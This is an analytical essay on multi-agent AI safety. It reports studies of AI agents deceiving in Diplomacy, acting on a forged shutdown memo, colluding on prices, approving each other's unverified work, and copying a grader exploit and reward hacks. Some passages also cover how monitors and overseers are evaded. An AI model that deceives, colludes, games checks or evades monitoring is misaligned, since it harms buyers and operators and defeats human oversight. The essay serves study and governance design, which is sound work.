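Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiated in ordinary language. It combined a dialogue module with a strategic one. The philosophy paper *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that it reached human-level performance at the game Diplomacy. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It planned its moves, then wrote messages that matched the plan. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, said it never backstabbed intentionally but sometimes changed its mind. On this account, Cicero's promises were sincere when it made them, even if it later broke them.

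Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England that it would defend them there, and told Germany when England believed the promise. A change of mind does not explain this well, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise. In another example, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and told a player who asked about the absence that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie had no obvious benefit and probably came from imitating human players.

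The two sides disagree partly about what deception is. Meta's defence concerns whether Cicero intended to mislead anyone, while Park and colleagues call it deception whenever an agent systematically creates false beliefs to serve some goal other than the truth. The second definition is more useful for governing agents, because a partner loses as much from a sincere promise that the agent breaks a turn later as from a lie. To be reliable, Cicero would have had to stick to its plans as well as report them accurately.

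*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) tested Cicero in two dozen further games with people and concluded that it won through tactics and had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

Later language models seem to be better at manipulation. In 2025 Alex Duffy, writing for the publication Every, described a series of Diplomacy games among general-purpose models that could message each other freely. OpenAI's o3 did best, which Duffy attributed largely to its ability to deceive opponents. In one game, o3 won Claude Opus 4's support by promising a draw, then eliminated Opus. These games were a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and both models are now more than a year old.

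### False information in Emergence World 2

Emergence World 2, a simulation that the company Emergence AI ran and published in September 2026, used a forged document to test how agents handle false information. The company built eight virtual cities with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven cities each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, built tools, kept memories and voted. They could amend their city's constitution if 70% of living agents agreed. Most cities ran for 16 days, but the Grok 4.3 city failed on the fourth day, when all its agents ran out of energy.

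On day 10, every remaining agent received a memo that appeared to come from the city's administrator. According to the memo, people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. No city's agents checked this claim before they started to act on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini city passed a law to preserve its legacy, and over the next five days it approved several more constitutional changes, one of which abolished the central bank. Some agents in the DeepSeek city investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to publish a correction.

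Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that in one scenario agents accepted false information from others without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not say whether the false information led to the vote, so this may not be a case of one agent lying about another to have it removed.

#### Would verification have helped?

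The DeepSeek agents' correction shows that agents could find out the memo was false. But if the Gemini agents had taken as long to check, they would have finished 87 minutes after passing their law. Agents therefore have to check claims before they vote, for instance under a rule that nobody can call a vote until an agent has confirmed the claim behind it. Emergence AI does not appear to have tested such a rule.

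A high voting threshold protects less when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten agents has a 30% chance of believing a forged memo. If they judge independently, the chance that at least seven believe it is about 1%. If they are copies of one model and all make the same mistake, that chance is 30%. Mixing models should help, although the agents in the mixed-model city did not check the memo first either.

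Agents also need to understand a claim before they can check it. Over time, the agents developed their own jargon. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the company's full report, reports that 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini city, 35% in the OpenAI city and 30% in the Claude city. Other language models judged which messages were unclear, so the figures do not measure how much a person would have failed to understand. The company's report cautions that shared jargon alone is not evidence that the agents meant to hide anything.

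Verification worked better in Ng and Shen's marketplace, where the public record of trades exposed generic lies, though not invented motives. So checking facts makes lying harder, but it also pushes a manipulator towards claims about intentions, which no record shows.

The evidence from Emergence World 2 is suggestive at best. Each single-model city ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. All the surviving cities received the forged memo, so there was no comparison city without it. The researchers wrote it, not a self-interested agent, and the agents had reason to believe a message that seemed to come from their administrator. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in dramatic failures, because it builds agent systems for businesses and has argued, in connection with an earlier version of the simulation, that such systems need safeguards outside the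 model.

### Persuasion that bypasses an agent's interests

Emergence AI also sent the agents phishing messages between days 4 and 7. The earlier messages contained a harmful link, and the last ones put harmful instructions directly in the text. In all seven cities that were still running, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some of these agents still interacted with the harmful content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. These agents already knew the messages were dangerous, so correcting a false belief would not have helped them.

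Ordinary contact with other agents may also change how a model behaves. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built the simulation partly to study how models from different families influence each other. In its first version, Claude agents had no recorded violence in a city of their own but committed theft and intimidation in one shared with other models, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The other agents may have influenced them, but the Claude agents may equally have been responding to a more dangerous city.

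#### A limit on influence

One proposed defence is to limit how strongly anyone can push agents to cooperate. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) distinguishes genuine cooperation from a "manipulative equilibrium", a stable state in which agents cooperate because of fear, misleading claims or pressure on the most exposed among them. The manipulator in the paper is a central planner that tries to increase cooperation by any means, rather than a self-interested agent.

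They simulated 80 agents on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Every ten steps, the language model Llama-3.3-70B proposed a message campaign. The researchers added other candidates, many of them deliberately manipulative, to make a pool of six. They then compared three ways of choosing from this pool:

- With no limits, the planner picks whatever should raise cooperation most.
- A simple filter bans fear, exaggeration, misleading claims and campaigns above a set intensity. The planner then picks the most intense campaign left.
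- Full governance applies the same bans, but then weighs the expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It also cuts the strength of every message by 30% and makes its effect fade faster.

The researchers judged the results with an Ethical Cooperation Score, $C \times A \times I \times F$, where $C$ is the cooperation rate, $A$ is autonomy, $I$ is the integrity of the information agents receive, and $F$ is how evenly the influence falls on hubs and other agents. Because the parts are multiplied, a low value for one lowers the whole score even if the others are high. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it and leaves out autonomy.

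| Measure | No limits | Simple filter | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Ethical Cooperation Score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
| Score without autonomy | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.752 |

With no limits, the planner chose a fear campaign every time and got the most cooperation but the lowest score. Full governance scored highest, but its lead over the simple filter was small. Over five repeated runs, full governance averaged 0.737 and the filter 0.726, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both were clearly above the planner's 0.650 without limits.

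#### Does the score measure manipulation?

The 80 agents are equations, not language models. Each has a disposition to cooperate $p$, an accumulated exposure to messages $e$ and a susceptibility $s$, and it cooperates with probability

$$P = \sigma(-0.25 + 2.1\,p + 0.85\,e\,s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Autonomy is

$$A = 1 - 0.18 \times (\text{average of } e\,s).$$

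Autonomy is therefore 1 minus exposure weighted by susceptibility. Full governance weakens messages and makes them fade, which reduces exposure and so raises autonomy by construction. It beats the simple filter only when the score includes the autonomy term, as the last row of the table shows. The experiment doesn't test whether 0.18 is the right weight.

The formula also treats all exposure alike. An agent that hears a sound argument ten times gets a lower autonomy score, even if it would have agreed after careful thought. The formula also ignores lasting changes in an agent's disposition. With the average starting values, an agent cooperates about 65% of the time without any messages, and the little exposure that remains under full governance raises this to about 67%. Cooperation actually reached 77%, so the agents' dispositions must have shifted during the run. If the messages caused that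 shift, the score leaves out most of their influence.

Researchers could test for manipulation more directly by telling agents how the planner chose its messages and seeing whether they still cooperate. They could do this with language-model agents, which can read the explanation and reconsider.

The test of the filter was also easy. It rejected 23 of the 60 candidates, and all 23 exceeded the intensity limit, so the bans on fear and misleading claims never rejected a candidate on their own. The candidates came with labels for their theme and type of claim. In real conversations, somebody would have to recognise a misleading message from its wording, and a careful manipulator would phrase it mildly. Llama itself consistently proposed factual campaigns with a moral theme. The researchers had added the fear campaigns, so the experiment does not show that a language model would turn to manipulation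 without limits.

The simulation shows that a planner rewarded only for cooperation will choose manipulative messages if they work best. A designer who measured only how often agents cooperate would have ranked that planner first. But limiting its influence is relatively simple, because every campaign comes from the planner. When agents can write to each other freely, the same limit would have to cover every private message between them.

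## When does cooperation among agents become collusion?

A manipulator harms another agent in the conversation, but agents that deal honestly with each other can also harm people outside it. The methods described so far help a group of agents reach an outcome its members prefer, and most of these methods work just as well when that outcome harms someone outside the group.

### A cartel solves the sellers' dilemma

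Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, which costs each of them $10 a unit to make. Each charges either $20 or $30. Three buyers each want one unit, which they value at $50, $40 and $25. They buy from the cheaper seller, and if the prices match, each seller gets half the sales on average. The table lists A's profit, B's profit and the buyers' combined gain, which is the value to them of the units they buy minus what they pay.

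| | B charges $30 | B charges $20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $30** | 20, 20, buyers 30 | 0, 30, buyers 55 |
| **A charges $20** | 30, 0, buyers 55 | 15, 15, buyers 55 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $20 is defection, so they earn $15 each when they could have earned $20 each by charging $30. The usual remedies for the dilemma also work here. If the sellers meet repeatedly and answer any price cut by charging $20 from then on, the high price can last if the chance of another round is at least (30 − 20)/(30 − 15), or two thirds. A contract that makes a lone undercutter pay its rival $16 makes charging $30 the dominant choice. An acting mediator could charge $30 for both sellers if both delegate.

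The cartel makes the sellers $10 better off together and the buyers $25 worse off. The $15 difference is lost because the third buyer no longer buys a unit that is worth $25 to her and costs $10 to make. A designer who counts only the agents' payoffs would record a gain of $10, while one who also counts the buyers would record a loss of $15. If there were no third buyer, the high price would move $20 from the buyers to the sellers and leave the total unchanged, so even the total would not show the harm to the buyers. A designer therefore has to count everyone the agents' choices affect, and look at each group's gain or loss as well as the total.

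Researchers distinguish collusion from cooperation in different ways. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a definition in which several actors jointly break rules to gain at others' expense. Secrecy seems a poor test, since two sellers that openly agree to charge $30 hurt buyers as much as two that agree to it secretly. A price cartel usually involves both harm and rule-breaking, but either can occur without the other.

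### What messages do to prices

Language models can propose a cartel without being told to. The forum report *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated market where agents had the goal of maximising profit and could chat if they chose. One seller suggested that they all ask for 63 in the next cycle and not undercut each other. Researchers also need to observe sellers that cannot talk to find out how the chat affects their behaviour.

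Agrawal and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated metals auction. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the main experiment, traded for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the bid and the ask. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in ten others they could not. Further sessions with messages added an overseer, pressure from the sellers' chief executive, or both.

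| Condition | Average trade price ($) | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure | 96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | 450 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. The evidence is clearest for attempts to collude. When sellers could talk, a smaller model that read their private reasoning found more signs of coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain, because the intervals for sessions with and without messages overlap.

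Sellers that could talk also seem to have earned less than those that couldn't. Dividing their profit by their average margin suggests that they sold only a little over half as many lots, presumably because buyers refused to pay their asking prices. Each missed trade wastes $20 that the buyer and seller could have shared. A poorly run cartel can therefore hurt buyers without making its members richer.

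The overseer was another agent that read every message between sellers and scored it for collusion. Sellers knew that they could lose their trading licence, and after a top score, the program permanently limited their messages to five characters. This oversight lowered the average price by more than $4. But it made almost no difference once the chief executive had warned sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not keep up their margins. In the same warning, the chief executive told them that management tracked the average price of their trades, which may explain why they held out for high prices and sold less as a result. Regulators may therefore achieve little by monitoring agents without also addressing their owners' demands.

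### Rules for firms that do not talk

Blocking messages would not rule out collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reviews studies in which both reinforcement-learning agents and language models kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how this can happen when two sellers delegate their pricing to the same pre-trained model.

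Firms can also divide markets between them. In Cournot competition, a standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms can both make two products at no cost, and each product sells for $12 minus $1 for every unit on the market. If the firms compete in both markets, each makes 4 units of each product in equilibrium. Both products then sell for $4, and each firm earns $32 in total. If the firms instead take one product each, each makes 6 units, sells them at $6 and earns $36.

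A firm could earn an extra $9 in the short run by selling 3 units in its rival's market. The rival would see this and could retaliate, and in repeated play that threat can keep the markets divided. Neither firm has to propose the division, because one can cut back on a product and wait to see whether the other responds. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that language-model firms divided markets like this without any direct messages.

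Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested two remedies in the same kind of market. They ran 90 simulations of two competing firms under each of three regimes, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The first regime placed no restraint on the firms, the second included a written prohibition on collusion in their prompts, and the third added enforcement. Under the third, a public document set out the possible violations, the sanctions and the ways back to good standing. One program looked for violations in the public market results, and another applied only the sanctions in the document and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed a firm's decisions directly.

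Enforcement lowered the average severity of collusion from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. This makes sense if the firms respond mainly to profit, since breaking an unenforced prohibition does not reduce their profits.

However, the enforcement program and the researchers' scale both relied on public signs of market division, so the firms may have learned partly to avoid the patterns that lead to sanctions, rather than to compete. The prices buyers pay would be a more direct measure of whether they benefited.

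### Agents that stop checking each other's work

Collusion can also defeat a safeguard. Operators may have agents review each other's work so that people don't have to, but this fails if the reviewers approve everything. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, studies how that can happen. According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the researchers gave pairs of agents a series of ten tasks, such as testing Python code, querying databases and extracting data.

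In every episode, each agent solved its own task, exchanged messages with its partner, and then accepted or rejected the partner's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the complete log of what the partner did. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but the agents could send only five messages of 200 characters. No complete log could fit, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject its partner's work every time.

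Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, set out the reward formally. Let $v_A$ be 1 if A accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let $y_B$ be 1 if B's work is correct and 0 if it is not. With $v_B$ and $y_A$ defined in the same way, both agents see the reward

$$R = 10\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v_A = y_B] + \mathbf{1}[v_B = y_A]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The pair therefore earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, whether or not the agent had any evidence. If the partner's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting blindly earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, $p$ was about 0.87, so accepting earned 8.7 points and following the rules earned 1.3.

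Across ten models, both agents accepted at least once in 93.6% of sequences. Rzeczpospolita reports that this became the norm in 79% of cases, that 66% of all episodes were collusive, and that pairs got there by three routes:

- **Open negotiation.** The agents agreed in the chat that they would both accept because the log would not fit. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of attempts.
- **Imitation.** One agent accepted without the log and earned the reward, and the other then lowered its own standards. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%).
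- **Silent convergence.** Both agents separately decided to ignore the rule. This was most common with Claude Opus 4.6 (68%).

Agents usually relaxed the rule in their private notes before they first accepted without evidence. They wrote these notes after each episode, and the notes stayed in their memory. Luo and colleagues analysed the published records and found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents followed this order. Among Qwen agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after writing a note relaxing the rule, compared with 11.4% after any other note.

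Unlike the members of a cartel, the agents in these pairs did not need an agreement to gain. A seller that raises its price alone earns nothing, so it needs some assurance about its rival. In the checking game, each verdict earns its own 10 points, and an agent gains by accepting, no matter what its partner does. This helps explain why so many pairs colluded without an agreement. "Collusion" here describes what the pair did together, whether or not they had agreed to it.

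### Does the impossible rule drive the result?

A rule that forces agents to reject all work, when the large majority of it is correct, is an odd test of obedience. The agents could also only accept or reject the work, with no other option such as reporting that they could not verify it. Cahyono considers it reasonable for agents to adapt to such a rule by accepting a summary.

The answer also depends on the definition of collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, measures how much a coalition harms the group's original objective. By that standard, accepting correct work without its log does little damage. But the operator wanted the check because some work is faulty. If each agent gets 13% of its tasks wrong, independently of the other, at least one error will get through in about 24% of the episodes in which both accept.

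Cahyono tested what sustains the behaviour with a shorter version of the game and three models. Without any reward, 15 pairs of each model played ten episodes, and no pair ever accepted each other's work, so the impossible rule is not enough on its own to produce collusion. Cahyono then took 15 pairs of each model that had begun to collude, saved their histories, and resumed each one with one change. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

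| Change | GPT-6 Luna (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the obstacle worked much better than removing the reward. Once complete logs could get through, the colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This is good evidence that the impossible rule matters, though it does not show that agents will always check when they can. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, even when there was room to send a complete log, the untrained Qwen model accepted work on the basis of one in only 40.5% of its verdicts. In the rest, it rejected the work or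 accepted it without the full log.

Reward alone does not explain the behaviour either. With the 10-point penalty, accepting earns $10p - 10$ on average, which is never more than zero, so rejecting is at least as good for any $p$. Two of the three models still accepted almost every time, although they may not have understood the purpose of the penalty, which was not explained. Rzeczpospolita also reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents just for accepting. The model apparently broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as an accurate judgement of the work.

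These results suggest that when agents can't follow a rule, they learn to follow its apparent purpose, and keep doing so after the reward is gone. An operator should first make sure that its agents can follow its rules.

#### Training agents to wait for evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the habit through training. One obvious method is to penalise an agent for accepting faulty work, but the penalty has to grow with the partner's reliability. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further $\lambda$ points. Accepting blindly still pays if

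$$\lambda < \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}.$$

The penalty needed to deter blind acceptance therefore grows as partners become more accurate. It has to exceed about 11 points if they are right 87% of the time, and 36 if they are right 95% of the time.

The researchers instead rewarded agents according to the evidence they had. An agent that accepted work without the log lost 1 point, even if the work was correct, and an agent that rejected work without the log earned nothing. With the log, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. On ten task sequences that the model had not seen in training, training with these rewards cut collusion by Qwen3.6-27B from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well it did its own tasks. The trained agents also kept rejecting when their partner was an untrained agent that accepted blindly.

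The method gives an operator more reliable reviewers, as long as a program can tell whether the evidence arrived. But it doesn't fix a bad rule. If the log cannot get through, the trained agents throw away good work more consistently than before.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods that people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents.

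| Method | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Reduce an agent's reward, remove its tools or exclude it |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel | Spare the first agent that reports, or pay other agents to find collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Log messages, actions and memory, and audit at random |
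| Market design | Container lines had to stop announcing planned price rises | Hide rivals' moves, restrict messages, mix models and admit newcomers |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff so that they don't grow close to an industry | Separate overseers from operators, deploy in stages and let people shut agents down |

The two sellers show how leniency can strengthen a weak sanction. The cartel earns each of them $5 more per round than competition does. If an authority detects it in one round out of ten and fines each seller $40, the expected fine is only $4 per round, so the cartel is still profitable. Now suppose the first seller to report the other pays no fine. A seller that sees a 25% chance of its partner reporting in a given round faces an expected fine of $13, which is more than the $5 it gains from the cartel. Even a 3% chance raises the expected fine to just above $5.

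This depends on sellers distrusting each other. A seller that reports avoids the $4 expected fine for that round but gives up a cartel worth $1 a round after fines. Two sellers that trust each other and expect many more rounds will therefore stay silent. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing if the reward for reporting is too generous.

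Market designers face a more basic conflict because cartels and useful cooperation depend on the same conditions. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easier when a small group meets repeatedly, can see what its members do, and can punish cheaters. These conditions also sustain a shared fishery. Hiding rivals' moves or shuffling partners weakens a cartel, but it also weakens reciprocity and reputation among agents whose cooperation harms nobody.

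#### Who is responsible?

Investigators of a human cartel can look for a meeting or an email, but agents that converge on collusion without communicating leave no agreement to find. An audit may establish that prices are too high without showing which agent, or which part of its training, is responsible. Private deals can leave even less evidence. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* describes agents that bargain over the last seat on a flight and could reach cartel-like outcomes without producing a public price that a regulator could check. An authority can avoid the question of intent by penalising outcomes, as the enforcement program in the Cournot markets did. But this may penalise a firm that never colluded and specialises only because it is better at making one product.

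A developer can evade sanctions on an agent, as it can a bad reputation, by relaunching a slightly altered copy with a clean record. Fining the owner would close this loophole, but Idowu and colleagues worry about punishing organisations for behaviour they did not program.

Cahyono's experiments suggest that collusion depends more on an agent's memory than on its name or model. When he stopped the reward and replaced one colluding agent with a copy that had no memory, the newcomer never accepted unverified work. Its partner, which kept its memory, still did so in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even when the newcomer ran on a different model (69 of 90 runs). Replacing agents or mixing models may therefore do little to stop collusion while one participant remembers the old arrangement. The result may not extend to markets,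 where some reinforcement-learning agents stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

#### Telling good cooperation from bad

Agents built on the same model may behave alike without coordinating, and competition also produces matching prices. The two sellers charge the same price whether they compete at $20 or collude at $30, so a monitor has to know roughly what the competitive price would be. That price is hard to estimate even in a simulation. In the metals auction, sellers that could message each other charged 52 cents more than the theoretical competitive price, but $2.81 more than sellers that could not. A new kind of market may have no competitive period to compare with.

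A monitor that treats all coordination as suspicious will discourage agents from cooperating where it would help everyone. One that looks only for known patterns gives colluding agents a reason to vary their behaviour, for example by adding noise to their prices or taking turns to win bids. Random audits make evasion harder because agents cannot predict when they will be checked. Language-model agents can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so even a complete log may not reveal everything they have told each other.

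## Is it safer to restrict agents' messages or to keep open channels and watch them?

Restricting messages can keep a bad idea from spreading among agents, but it can also keep agents from warning each other about it. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued for keeping channels open in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2026). They were studying how a large group of agents collaborates when some of the agents began to cheat and others tried to stop them.

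### How cheating spread

The researchers ran 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated mathematics conference. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The problems ranged from exercises to conjectures that nobody has proved. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the platform automatically added every proof its grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit, but only the grader enforced this. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the grader did not fully check whether a proof established the intended statement.

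In the first documented run, the agents honestly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes, or about one every 92 seconds. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and got a fake proof accepted. Other agents found fake proofs in the library, worked out the method and wrote it into their own notes. Some also passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, or about one every 48 seconds.

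Nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule and exploited the flaw, and five more joined them after first holding back. Another 24, whom the researchers call whistleblowers, refused to cheat and objected in some way. The remaining 62 never noticed and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left. All the agents had the same model and core instructions and differed only in a randomly assigned mathematical persona. According to tbreak, the researchers saw the same kinds of behaviour in independent runs.

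### Why honest agents started to cheat

The platform permanently locked each problem once it had accepted a proof, so honest agents had to finish their proofs before cheaters claimed the problems. If the cheaters claimed problems at a steady rate and in random order over the 27 minutes, an agent that began a 10-minute proof at the start would have had a 63% chance of finishing before someone else claimed the problem. If it began 10 minutes later, its chance would have been 41%. Honest agents therefore had more reason to cheat as more agents cheated, so a few early cheaters could lead others to cheat.

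The warning in the instructions also stopped working. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the researchers' explanation of why agents changed sides. Some saw fake proofs enter the library without any penalty and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others tried to compete honestly, repeatedly lost problems to agents that had done a fraction of the work, and gave up. The firms in the simulated Cournot markets had similarly largely ignored an unenforced written ban on collusion.

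### Why the whistleblowers could not stop it

One agent, prover-beta, looked through the library after losing a difficult problem and discovered the fake proofs. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a private test but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen their problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed better checks.

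The agents could not remove a fake proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. They could complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Going on strike or leaving may have helped the cheats by leaving them with fewer competitors. Tbreak quotes the researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

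The researchers recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, a way to settle disputes, and a say for agents in making the rules, all taken from Ostrom's work on shared resources. They did not test these remedies, and the speed of the cheating would have made some of them hard to use. A vote of all 100 agents might have failed because 62 did not know there was a problem. Whistleblowers made up 63% of the 38 that did know, so a vote among those agents could have passed. It would be faster to freeze all open problems as soon as one agent submits a test that reproduces a flaw, as prover-rho could have done. A program could run the test in seconds, and a person could then decide who deserved credit.

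Requiring such a test would also protect agents from false accusations, which others might believe without checking, as they did with the forged memo in Emergence World 2. Agents may also escalate disputes without being asked to. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents in a shared codebase conflicting goals, such as rewriting it in different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and sometimes resorted to sabotage. Giving agents unlimited power to punish each other would therefore be risky.

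### Does the study show that open channels are safer?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that agents without a legitimate way to communicate will set up channels that nobody monitors. According to The Indian Express, they want designers to offer channels that agents will want to use and that people can monitor and audit. The whistleblowers' actions support part of this argument. They found the fake proofs in a library that every agent could read, and they warned others through the same messaging system the cheats used.

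The Next Web goes further and claims that cutting off communication would have prevented the audit but not the cheating. The study can't show this, because the researchers did not run the experiment without communication. Some cheating would probably have happened anyway, since the first agent to cheat found the flaw by itself. But other agents copied the method from the library or learned it in messages. Without the library and messages, they would have had to discover it themselves.

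The study also does not show how well monitoring works, because no person was watching the channels during the run. All the agents could read the library, but most were busy with their own proofs and did not notice what was happening. A person or program assigned to check the library might have become suspicious when the group began solving its hardest problems almost twice as fast as the earlier ones.

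### What makes agents copy a cheat?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a particular test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such forbidden code to pass the faulty test.

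Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, a program marked code as accepted if it passed all the visible tests, including the faulty one, and rejected otherwise. In teams whose record contained only the members' own work, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others, which would exaggerate this gap. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and changed one feature at a time. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

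| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| No code from teammates | 44 |
| One cheat, marked accepted | 96 |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
| Accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82 |
| Cheat with no mark | 64 |
| Cheat with no mark and a warning | 21 |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |

The cheating rate in the first row is high because the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid left the sentence out of the two conditions in which the cheat had no mark, so those results are not directly comparable with the ones for accepted cheats.

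Cheating spread among these agents even though they were not competing for a limited number of problems, so it can spread without a race like the one in the DeepMind study. Agents may have taken the acceptance of a cheat as a sign that the rule did not matter, as the DeepMind agents concluded when they called their warning a bluff. The cheat also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why a third of them cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat.

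Warnings were much less effective once the program had accepted a cheat, which helps explain why the DeepMind whistleblowers had so little influence. In another experiment without acceptance marks, one visible cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and to 2 when two did.

Vaid also planted one cheat and some honest agents in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Three rounds after the cheat first spread, 30% of agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. No agent cheated on the next problem, so the habit did not always last.

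The results suggest treating a library of work differently from a message board. Agents in the DeepMind study learned the cheat mainly from proofs that the platform had accepted and published automatically. A designer could leave the board open for warnings but hold back each proof until a stricter check has approved it. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The delay would slow honest agents that build on each other's work. Hiding rejected work might help too, but Vaid did not test this. Limiting the length of messages is riskier, because it can stop agents from sharing evidence, as it did in the earlier checking game.

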